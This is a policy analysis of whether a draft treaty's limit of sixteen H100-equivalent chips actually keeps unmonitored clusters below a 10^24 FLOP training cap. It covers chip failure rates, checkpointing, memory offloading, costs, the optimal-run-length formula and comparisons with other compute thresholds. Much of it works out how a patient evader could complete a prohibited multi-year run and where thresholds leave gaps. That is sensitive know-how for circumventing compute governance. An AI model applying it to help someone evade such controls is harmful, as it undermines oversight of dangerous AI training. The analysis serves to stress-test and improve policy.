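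Officials should use achieved speeds to forecast how long an evader would probably take, what the electricity would cost, or how many chances inspectors would have to notice the run. Using peak speeds would make a chip limit look weaker than it is against all but the most skilled evaders.

The choice of speed has a large effect on the limit. To keep a cluster from reaching 10^24 FLOP within two years, an authority could permit 48 H100s if it assumed DeepSeek's rate. If it assumed the FP8 peak, it could permit eight, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible lower limit. If the chips were GB300s running entirely in FP4, it could permit only 2.7 H100-equivalents and still guarantee that the cluster stayed below the cap.

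A guarantee based on today's peak speed also stops holding when a manufacturer adds a faster format, because a new chip can perform more operations per second while counting as the same number of H100-equivalents. An authority could avoid this by limiting raw operations per second in a chip's fastest format. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 31,700 trillion FLOP/s in FP8. If that were the limit, the one-year floor would hold for every chip, and an owner of GB300s could keep about 5.3 H100-equivalents instead of sixteen. Owners whose work needs FP16 could reasonably object, since the rule would cut their permitted speed by two-thirds because of a format they never use.

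## Whether a small cluster can train for years

Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP at their 16-bit peak, and four to six years at the speeds Meta and DeepSeek achieved. An owner who wanted a working model at the end would need five things to be true:

- The cap counts a total, however long the run takes.
- The chips can keep working for years.
- The model fits in the cluster's memory while it trains.
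- The owner can get enough text and pay for the hardware.
- One very long run produces a usable model.

If any of these five conditions failed, a limit of sixteen chips would enforce the cap by itself. All five hold at 10^24 FLOP, although the model only just fits on the chips and a serious mistake could delay the owner by years.

### A cap without a clock

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets no period over which its cap of 10^24 FLOP counts, so the count never resets. Sixteen H100s at their 16-bit peak perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year and would exceed the cap after about two years of training. If the cap applied per year, they could train forever without breaking it. But the draft does not limit the hours a small cluster may run. Its chips may stay outside declared facilities as long as nobody uses them for prohibited training, and this rule does not physically prevent a longer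 run.

The rules could change during such a long run. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can immediately change the FLOP thresholds or the permitted cluster size if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. If the limit fell to eight chips halfway through a two-year run, an owner who gave up half the cluster would need two more years to finish instead of one.

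### Interruptions and checkpoints

A run on many chips normally stops when one of them fails, because every chip has to finish its share of a step before the next step can begin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, faulty chip memory caused 72, and the rest had causes ranging from software bugs to network cables. That is about one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a run on sixteen chips would be interrupted about every 130 days, or five or six times in two years.

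Other operators report both higher and lower interruption rates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 chips. *LLM360 K2* (2025) covers an open model with 65 billion parameters, and the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives a figure for the BLOOM model. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's experience with 1,024-chip jobs, and *Unicron* (2024) examines failures on Alibaba's cloud. The table converts their rates to sixteen chips, assuming that interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips.

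| Source | Reported rate | Interval on 16 chips | Interruptions in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 220 days | 3 |
| *LLM360 K2* | Almost weekly on 480 chips | 210 days | 3 or 4 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 chips | 130 days | 5 or 6 |
| *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (BLOOM) | 1–2 a week on 384 chips | 84–170 days | 4–9 |
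| *TrainMover* | One every 7.9 hours on 1,024 chips | 21 days | 35 |
| *Unicron* | 1–7 a week on 128 chips | 8–56 days | 13–91 |

Engineers limit the work lost to failures by saving checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of everything the run needs to continue, mainly the parameters and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each of them. After a failure, the cluster loads the latest checkpoint and repeats only the work done since.

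Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. The research organisation Epoch AI works out the best interval in *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*. If a save takes s hours, the cluster saves every t hours, and interruptions come every m hours on average, then:

share of time lost = s / t + t / (2m)

The 2 appears because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when t is the square root of 2 × s × m. A model suited to 10^24 FLOP has a checkpoint of about 1.1 terabytes, which takes less than four minutes to write to a fast drive at 5 gigabytes per second. With an interruption every 130 days, saving about every 19 hours would keep the loss to 0.6% of the time, or four to five days in two years. Even with an interruption every eight days, the worst rate in the table, saving every five hours would keep the loss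 to about 2.5%.

Restarting takes time too. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that put a server in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, out of service for 23 hours. Six such failures would stop a small cluster for less than a week in total. A memory error on Delta went on for 17 days because no monitoring system alerted anyone to reset the chip. An owner of two servers would need an automatic alarm, but probably not a full-time engineer, because Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days on a cluster a thousand times larger.

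Small clusters lose less training time to failures than large ones. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes and, with ordinary methods, takes up to ten minutes to recover, so it trains only 44% of the time.

A faulty chip can return a wrong number without any warning and without stopping the run, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to such errors, which works out to one every 25 years on sixteen chips. For the later Meta run, the rate was about one every eleven years. Both figures leave out errors that nobody noticed. Salpekar and colleagues found 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. An owner who keeps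 old checkpoints can go back to one from before the error.

### How long the chips last

Most interruptions end with a restart, but some chips fail for good. TrendForce, a market-research firm, cites an estimate, based on Meta's data, that about 9% of H100s would fail each year. This probably overstates permanent losses, because it counts every interruption caused by a faulty chip or its memory as a dead chip. At 9% a year, about three of sixteen chips would fail within two years.

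Longer records come from Titan, a supercomputer that ran on 18,688 NVIDIA chips from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this record for its average chip life of 2.8 years and failure rate of 0.3 a year. That rate looks too high, because it implies that about a quarter of the chips would fail in the first year. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) counts 4,220 failures among 19,319 older Titan chips, or 22%, over their whole time in service. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues found in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) that reliability depended on how well the chips shed heat.

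*AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, disputes the common claim that data-centre chips last three years at most. He points out that more than 95% of the chips in Titan's best-cooled section survived three years, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* attributes the three-year claim to an unnamed architect at Google's parent company, Alphabet, while Goedecke traces it to what looks like a paid interview with an anonymous expert.

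Replacing a broken chip would be awkward under the draft treaty. Inspectors would track newly made AI chips until they reached declared facilities, so a replacement would have to come from older stock. The broken chip would also still count as a working one until the authorities certified its destruction, so adding a replacement before then would take the owner over the limit of sixteen.

An owner who never replaced a chip could still finish the run, which needs about 32 chip-years at the H100's 16-bit peak. If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year and the others took over their work, the cluster would finish in 2.2 years instead of two. At DeepSeek's achieved speed, the run needs 96 chip-years and would take about 8.6 years instead of six. At Titan's supposed failure rate of 0.3 a year, the faster cluster would need three years, but the slower one would never finish, because its sixteen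 chips would provide only about 53 chip-years before the last one failed. Chip failures alone could therefore stop the run only if the chips were both slow and far less durable than most of the evidence suggests.

### Fitting the model on the chips

Training takes about 6 × P × D operations, for P parameters and D tokens, so a developer with a fixed number of operations has to divide them between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that P and D should grow at the same rate. The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their prediction. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

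The ratio comes from a formula for the size of a model's prediction errors:

error = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. Experiments give α and β about the same value, so for a fixed P × D, the error is lowest when the second and third terms are equal. This happens when D / P = (B / A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that α ≈ 0.35 and B ≈ 2.85 × A reproduce the rule, since 2.85^(1/0.35) is about 20.

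Training a model with P parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × P × 20P, or 120 × P², FLOP. Setting this equal to 10^24 FLOP gives about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, or about 14 bytes per parameter for a model with 91 billion parameters. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates that ordinary 16-bit training stores at least 12 bytes per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take two bytes each, and Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages of four bytes each. For 91 billion parameters, that comes to about 1,100 gigabytes, which leaves less than 12 gigabytes per chip for the intermediate results of each calculation. Recomputing some of those results instead of storing them can save memory, but it slows training.

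The model therefore fits in the chips' memory, but small changes in the assumptions would make it too large. If the owner stored each parameter in four bytes instead of two, for greater accuracy, no memory would be left for intermediate results. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also varies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that developers with higher-quality text should use fewer tokens per parameter, and therefore train a larger model. At ten tokens per parameter, the best model for 10^24 FLOP would have 129 billion parameters and need about 1,550 gigabytes.

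At 10^25 FLOP, the rule gives a model with 289 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. Training it would need about 3,460 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least 44 H100s. Sixteen H100s have only 4.4 bytes per parameter.

But memory limits which model the owner can train, not how many operations the chips can perform. The owner could keep the 91-billion-parameter model and train it on 18 trillion tokens, which also takes 10^25 FLOP. That is 200 tokens per parameter, ten times what the rule recommends. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers often exceed the recommended ratio deliberately, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on about 2,000 tokens per active parameter.

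With the values above, the part of the error that training can remove would be about 8% larger for the smaller model than for the ideal one. A developer who split the operations ideally could match the smaller model with about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the shortage of memory would waste roughly a third of the computation. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from models with at most about 16 billion parameters. Sixteen H100s would need about 20 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, but the same trade-off applies to larger clusters that are short of memory.

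### Using the servers' memory

The chips' own memory doesn't have to hold the whole model. Yuan and colleagues trained models with up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They kept the parameters, gradients and running averages in the server's 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory and sent the model to the chip one layer at a time. The chip did each layer's calculations, returned the gradients and discarded the layer, and the server's main processor updated the parameters.

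To avoid waiting for data, the chip works on one layer while the next is arriving. Without this overlap, the speed fell by 31%. On an A100 with an ordinary connection to the server, the system trained a 32-billion-parameter model at 114 trillion FLOP/s. That is 37% of the A100's peak, about the same share as Meta's H100s may have reached with Llama 3.1 405B. Training this way may therefore not be much slower than ordinary training.

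The experiments were much smaller than a run of 10^24 FLOP. In the accuracy tests, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on about 276,500 mathematics problems, using one chip per run. They describe extending the system to several chips as the next step.

The draft treaty's memory limit counts only the memory on the chips. A server with H200s can hold two to four terabytes of ordinary memory, which Yuan and colleagues price at $5 to $12 per gigabyte. Two such servers could hold the 289-billion-parameter model, and the memory would cost at most about $42,000. A limit on chip memory therefore doesn't firmly cap model size.

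### Text and money

At four bytes per token, 1.8 trillion tokens take up about seven terabytes, which fits on one server's drives. Over two years the cluster would need about 29,000 tokens, or 116 kilobytes, a second, which an ordinary internet connection could supply. Companies have collected far more text than this. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla in 2022. An owner with less text could reuse it several times, although a model learns less from repeated text than from new text.

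Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, and Scher and colleagues note that individuals rarely own that many. Replacing three failed chips would add about $94,000, and two terabytes of ordinary memory would cost between $10,000 and $24,000. The owner would also pay for staff, cooling and electricity, but a small company, a university department or a rich individual could afford the hardware.

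### A usable model from one run

Slow training does not in itself produce a worse model. Each parameter update depends on the batch of text and the current parameters, not on how long the calculation takes. Meta trained on batches of up to 16 million tokens, and a small cluster can handle large batches by processing them in portions and adding up the gradients before it updates the parameters. With batches of eight million tokens, each step on sixteen H100s would take at least four and a half minutes, and the run would have about 228,000 steps. A cluster of 16,384 H100s could do the same run in 17 hours at peak speed and would produce the same model, apart from rounding differences.

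Published runs are much shorter than two years, but some have lasted for months. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates about 215 days for a model with 40 billion parameters.

The difference between 17 hours and two years matters most when something goes wrong. A large developer that picks bad settings can start again the next day, but the owner of a small cluster may not get a second attempt. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) says that even large developers can usually train their biggest models only once, so they have to estimate the best settings beforehand.

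Developers use small models to work out how to train a large one, and the owner of sixteen chips could do the same. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from smaller models how to train Chinchilla, which shows that the method can work. A model with a tenth as many parameters as the full model, trained on a tenth as many tokens, takes 10^22 FLOP, or about a week on sixteen chips at the H100's 16-bit peak. Ten such tests would add about ten weeks to a two-year project. The owner could also copy a published recipe.

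Small tests can also mislead. An earlier analysis recommended larger models and less text because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the researchers had extrapolated from the early stages of training instead of from finished runs. Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3 were both trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, far below the ratio that Chinchilla's success later supported. Other problems appear only late in a run. The 4-bit recipe that failed for Agrusa and colleagues after about 300 billion tokens would have failed about four months into the two-year run, and the week-long test would have missed it because it covered only 180 billion tokens.

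Such a failure need not waste the whole run, because the owner can return to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings. The K2 project saved 360 checkpoints. Over a two-year run, that would be one every two days, and storing them would cost about $40,000 at Yuan and colleagues' price for solid-state drives. The owner could test the model during training to see if it stopped improving. Developers also change the training recipe during a run. Meta, for example, increased the batch size twice, added more mathematics and recent web text, and reduced the share of data that turned out to be poor.

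An owner can't easily change the model's size or basic design halfway through, so a bad choice could still waste most of the run. Copying a design that others have already trained at that scale would avoid most of this risk, but an owner who tried a new design could lose years of work.

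## Whether anyone would train for that long

Nobody is known to have trained a model for two years, the time sixteen H100s need to perform 10^24 FLOP at their 16-bit peak. Epoch AI lists the training times of more than a hundred notable models published since 2010, and the longest is 296 days, for OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. There is also an economic argument that a developer planning a very long run should wait and start later with better technology. That argument depends on how fast the technology improves, and a treaty that capped training would probably slow the improvement.

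### How long frontier runs last

The table shows some of the language models on Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 38 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
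| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |

Epoch AI took 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Their training times grew by about 1.4 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Most of the growth in the table came before 2023, and the largest runs since then have taken about three months. The trend line reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, which implies about seven months in November 2026. That month, gw (2026) wrote in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that outside estimates of how long the largest runs took were three to four months.

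In the table, the developers with less computing power had the longer runs. Training Grok 3 took about 130 times as many operations as training EXAONE 4.0, in two-thirds of the time. A developer who can get more chips usually prefers a bigger cluster to a longer wait, but an evader with sixteen chips can't build a bigger cluster.

### Why a late start can win

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, asked when a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline should buy chips and start training. Chips bought later do more operations per dollar, but have less time to run before the deadline. If the operations per second that a dollar buys grow at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T performs, per dollar:

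F = H₀ × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

H₀ is what a dollar buys at time zero. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g × (T − S) = 1, so the best run length is:

L = T − S = 1 / g

Delaying the start of a run by a week means using slightly faster chips for slightly less time. If more than 1/g remains before the deadline, where g is the growth rate of chip speed, the delay increases the total computation done by the deadline. With less time left, it reduces the total.

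Suppose the deadline is eight years away and g is 0.281, the figure that Sevilla and colleagues used for chips. The totals here are in years of work by the chips that the budget would buy today. A developer who starts at once gets 8. One who waits two years gets chips 1.75 times as fast and runs them for six years, for a total of 10.5. Waiting about four and a half years gives the maximum, 12.4, and waiting seven years gives only 7.1. Moving the deadline changes the best starting date but not the best training time, which stays at 1/0.281, or about 3.56 years.

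An evader may have a target but no particular deadline. A 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, covers the case of someone who wants to finish a fixed calculation as early as possible. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, waiting to start helps only if the calculation would take more than 26 months on today's computer. In that case, the best plan is to wait until a new computer could finish it in 26 months. This threshold is again 1/g, where g is the growth rate for an 18-month doubling time.

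### From 3.55 years to 8.6 months

The figure of 3.55 years accounts only for better chips. Methods improve too, so a developer who starts later gets more from each operation. Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that the computation needed to match one image-recognition program fell 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541 a year. Adding this to the rate for chips shortened the best length for a training run to 1 / (0.281 + 0.541), or 1.22 years.

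They also allowed for budgets that grow while the developer waits, which cut the best run length to about six and a half months. This effect disappears in the hardware calculation if the developer can add chips during the run, because the developer then doesn't need to delay the start until the money arrives.

Epoch AI has since updated the inputs. Hardware price-performance improves about 1.35 times a year, and the computation needed for a given result falls about threefold. The rate g for each is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor:

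g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.300 + 1.099 = 1.399

L = 1 / 1.399 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. A two-year run lies well outside it.

But developers don't appear to choose run lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a forum post based on a 2023 research project, examined 95 runs and found that the average run used a type of chip that was two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Developers who trained for longer did not tend to have worse chips, as they would if they were accepting older chips in order to train for longer. People from EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the researchers that progress was too hard to predict for such planning. In a reply to the post, a member of Epoch AI wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against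 the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

The observed lengths were nevertheless consistent with all the calculated limits except the shortest, 5.4 months. The reply still predicted that a limit of about a year would hold, at least while hardware and algorithms kept improving as fast as they had. The formula therefore works better as an upper limit than as a description of how developers behave, and that limit rises when progress slows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also notes that runs could last longer than a year if developers expected progress or investment to slow.

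### What a halt does to the best length

The run lengths below come from applying Sevilla and colleagues' formula to a cluster under a chip limit. Sevilla and colleagues did not do this themselves, so the run lengths are not published estimates.

Better hardware generally wouldn't let an owner at the limit train faster. A new chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents, so the owner could keep only half as many. Cheaper chips would save money, but the limit restricts the owner to about $500,000 worth anyway. The exception is a chip with a faster number format, which the owner would struggle to get because the draft treaty would track new chips.

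That leaves better software as the only reason to delay starting a training run. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of x each year, the best length for the run is 1 / ln x years.

| Fall in computation needed per year | Best run length | FLOP on 16 H100s at 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 2.9 months | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 4-fold | 8.7 months | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 10.9 months | 4.5 × 10^23 |
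| 1.9-fold | 19 months | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.5 years | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 1.2-fold | 5.5 years | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| No improvement | No limit | No limit |

If software improved threefold a year, the best run on sixteen H100s would use just under half of 10^24 FLOP. If it improved 1.5-fold a year, the best run would exceed the cap. If methods stopped improving, there would be no benefit in waiting for better ones, and every extra month of training would add to the total.

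The best run reaches the cap if the time to cap is no longer than 1 / ln x years, where x is the factor by which software improves each year. For sixteen H100s at their 16-bit peak, x must be below about 1.65. The threshold rises to 2.7 at their 8-bit peak and falls to about 1.2 at the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved. For GB200 chips running mostly in FP4, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 8.7 months at peak, the threshold is about four, so a developer with those chips might pass the cap even at today's rate of progress.

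Training somewhat longer than the best length also loses fairly little. Suppose an owner has two years before a deadline and software becomes three times as efficient each year. Starting at once gives 10^24 FLOP with today's methods. Waiting 13 months and training for the remaining 11 gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP with methods 3.3 times as efficient, equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP with today's methods. Starting at once therefore gives a third less effective compute. With six years before the deadline and the same rate of progress, starting at once would give only about 2% of what a late start would.

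### How fast methods would improve

Most estimates of the current rate are between three- and fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three in that range, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives several-fold a year for pre-training. The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach a given score on a combined index of tests.

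Training methods may have started improving faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict a fixed set of text, and found that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. But bigger runs also reduce this error, so the figures don't show how fast methods alone improved. gw thinks OpenAI was applying two years of accumulated research at once while also scaling up its runs, which it had failed to do for two years.

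A halt would change the conditions behind all these estimates, most obviously by stopping runs from growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. In small runs, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated a total gain of less than a hundredfold after adding other innovations from the literature. A hundredfold gain in eleven years is about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate the best run would last about two and a half years.

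They attribute most of the difference to innovations that help more as runs get bigger. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In their tests, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent improvement would have been far smaller if runs had not grown. If runs stayed at 10^24 FLOP, that source of progress would stop. But the models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the 91 billion that suit a run of 10^24 FLOP, so the rate of 1.5 is a rough guide at best.

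Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found somewhat faster progress in small runs. They combined the public model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained the combinations on up to 10^19 FLOP. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year. At that rate, the best run would last 19 months.

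Research might also adapt to a halt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long shortage of computation could lead researchers to develop methods that make better use of small runs, as university labs already do to some extent. This would not take much hardware. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in its catalogue.

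Governments could restrict the research itself, and Barnett thinks they would have to for a halt to last more than a few months. He proposes tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, though he expects this to work much less well once AI systems can do the research. Such restrictions would keep the cap meaningful, but they would also take away an evader's reason to wait. At threefold progress, an evader with sixteen H100s does best with a run that stops short of the cap. If the restrictions cut progress to 1.5-fold, the best run would exceed the cap.

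### Carrying a half-trained model over

The formula assumes that a developer who starts now must use today's methods until the run ends. In practice, developers can continue from a checkpoint with new text, new settings or new chips. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* cites people from EleutherAI as saying that OpenAI changed the hardware partway through training GPT-4. If developers could add every improvement to a run in progress, they would have no reason to delay starting, however fast methods improved.

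Improvements differ in this respect. Suppose those that work in the middle of a run raise efficiency at a rate h, and those that require a fresh start raise it at a rate k. Maximizing the useful computation by the deadline then gives:

L = ln(1 + h / k) / h

If methods improve threefold a year and half of that progress (measured in logarithms) carries over to a run already under way, the best run lasts about 15 months instead of 11. Patel and Han's figures allow a less arbitrary split. An owner can switch to better text at any time, but most changes to the model's design require a new model. Counting all the gains from text as h (0.41 a year) and all those from recipes as k (0.22) gives a best length of 2.6 years instead of 19 months, long enough for sixteen H100s to perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Patel and Han warn that better text may matter less for large models, and a smaller h with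 the same k would make the best run even longer, up to about 4.6 years if better text brought no gains.

After a large change to a model's design or training, though, starting again is often better than continuing. OpenAI changed the design and settings of OpenAI Five throughout its training, then trained a second version from scratch with the final settings. The new version needed about 20% of the training and won 98% of its games against the original. A developer who had spent years training an LSTM could not have turned it into a transformer, because the two designs use their parameters differently. Magic, which builds AI for programming, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. If that ratio held for smaller runs, an owner who obtained Magic's recipe could match a year of training with DeepSeek's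 in about a week.

But an owner who already has the chips can train a first model while waiting for better methods, at the cost of electricity and whatever else the chips might have earned. Halfway through a two-year run, the owner should restart if new methods that can't be added to the old model have more than doubled what each operation achieves, since the remaining year would then produce more than two years with the old methods. If methods improve threefold a year and none of that progress can be added to the old model, the owner should restart. If they improve only 1.5-fold a year, the owner should finish the run.

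## Choosing the run length behind a chip limit

Any rule that pairs a training cap with a chip limit rests on an assumption, stated or not, about how long people will train. The time to cap is the training cap divided by the speed of the largest cluster the limit permits, and the limit keeps a patient owner below the cap only for that long. The planning horizon is the longest run that a rule-maker decides to guard against. If the time to cap is shorter than the planning horizon, the chip limit doesn't enforce the cap.

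### Run lengths in three published proposals

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues implies a run length of two years. Sixteen H100s running at half their FP8 peak perform about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days and the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in two years.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, set reporting thresholds of 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters and 10^26 operations for models. A cluster at that speed needs 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. The order counted a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, so a real run would take longer, about 23 days at 50% utilization. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that it was unclear which number format the government meant. The cluster threshold corresponds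 to about 101,000 H100s in FP16 but about 50,500 in FP8.

Under the order, whose text is on GovInfo, the US government's document service, companies developing the most powerful models had to report on their training, security and safety tests. Separately, anyone who acquired or owned a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whatever they used it for, so the cluster threshold did not exist to enforce the model threshold.

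One clause of the order combined the two thresholds, but it left a gap for slow runs. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained potentially dangerous models. Until the department chose its own definition, a model counted only if training it took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 FLOP/s. A foreign customer using a cluster a tenth as fast could have performed 10^26 operations in 116 days at peak speed without its model counting. That is only a few weeks longer than the largest runs usually take.

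Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, proposes a training cap of 10^27 FLOP in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Its *Appendixes* add a speed threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s. A remote "governor" would receive data on the use of chips in any faster cluster, and those chips would need its regular permission to keep working. A cluster just below the threshold would need about 32 years to reach the training cap.

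Aguirre did not derive his speed threshold from the cap. He also wants developers to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, and he notes that a cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s would perform 10^25 FLOP in several months (about 116 days). A further limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to how fast any AI system may run, so it restricts finished models.

| Proposal | Training compute | Cluster speed | Time to reach it | Effect of the speed line |
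|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, prohibited above | 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 2 years | Keeps unmonitored clusters from finishing a prohibited run |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, reported above | 10^20 FLOP/s | 11.6 days | Owner reports the cluster |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^25 FLOP, reported above | 10^18 FLOP/s | 116 days | Developer reports the model |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP, prohibited above | 10^18 FLOP/s | 32 years | Chips need remote permission |

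Only the draft treaty relies on a chip limit alone to keep unmonitored clusters below a prohibited level of training compute. Its time to cap, which is far shorter than Aguirre's, therefore deserves the most scrutiny.

### Why MIRI chose sixteen

Scher and colleagues say in their notes to the draft that they wanted people to be able to do small runs freely on undeclared chips but find it impractical to reach the prohibited level. They also think whatever sixteen H100s can train "in a realistic time frame" probably poses minimal risk, provided the treaty's ban on advanced AI research holds. They don't say how long a realistic time frame is.

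The drafters' other reasons for choosing a limit of sixteen H100s are unrelated to training time. Very few individuals own more than that, and nobody would exceed it by accident with a few old gaming consoles. The drafters say they chose sixteen partly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce, since searchers would have to find smaller clusters.

The paper concedes that the limit may need to be lowered, for example to eight H100-equivalents, which would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP on its assumptions.

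The two-year figure therefore results partly from chip prices and how small a cluster inspectors can find. It is also short compared with the halt the treaty's drafters want, which could last decades. Sixteen H100s could complete several two-year runs in that time.

### The objection that sixteen is too low

Other readers find the limit much too strict. One objection is that sixteen H100s, at 50% of their FP16 peak, would need about 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of recent years, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is far longer than any ban would last. Those runs have not caused a catastrophe, so the objector would allow a cluster that needs about 50 years to match them, which is 64 H100s after allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

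The drafters replied that most of the disagreement is about the cap. The runs in the objection are 500 times larger than the draft allows, so the objection's 2,000 years becomes four years under the draft's cap. The drafters also count FP8 speed, which halves that to two years. On their assumptions, an owner with 64 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, so the more generous limit is too high for their cap.

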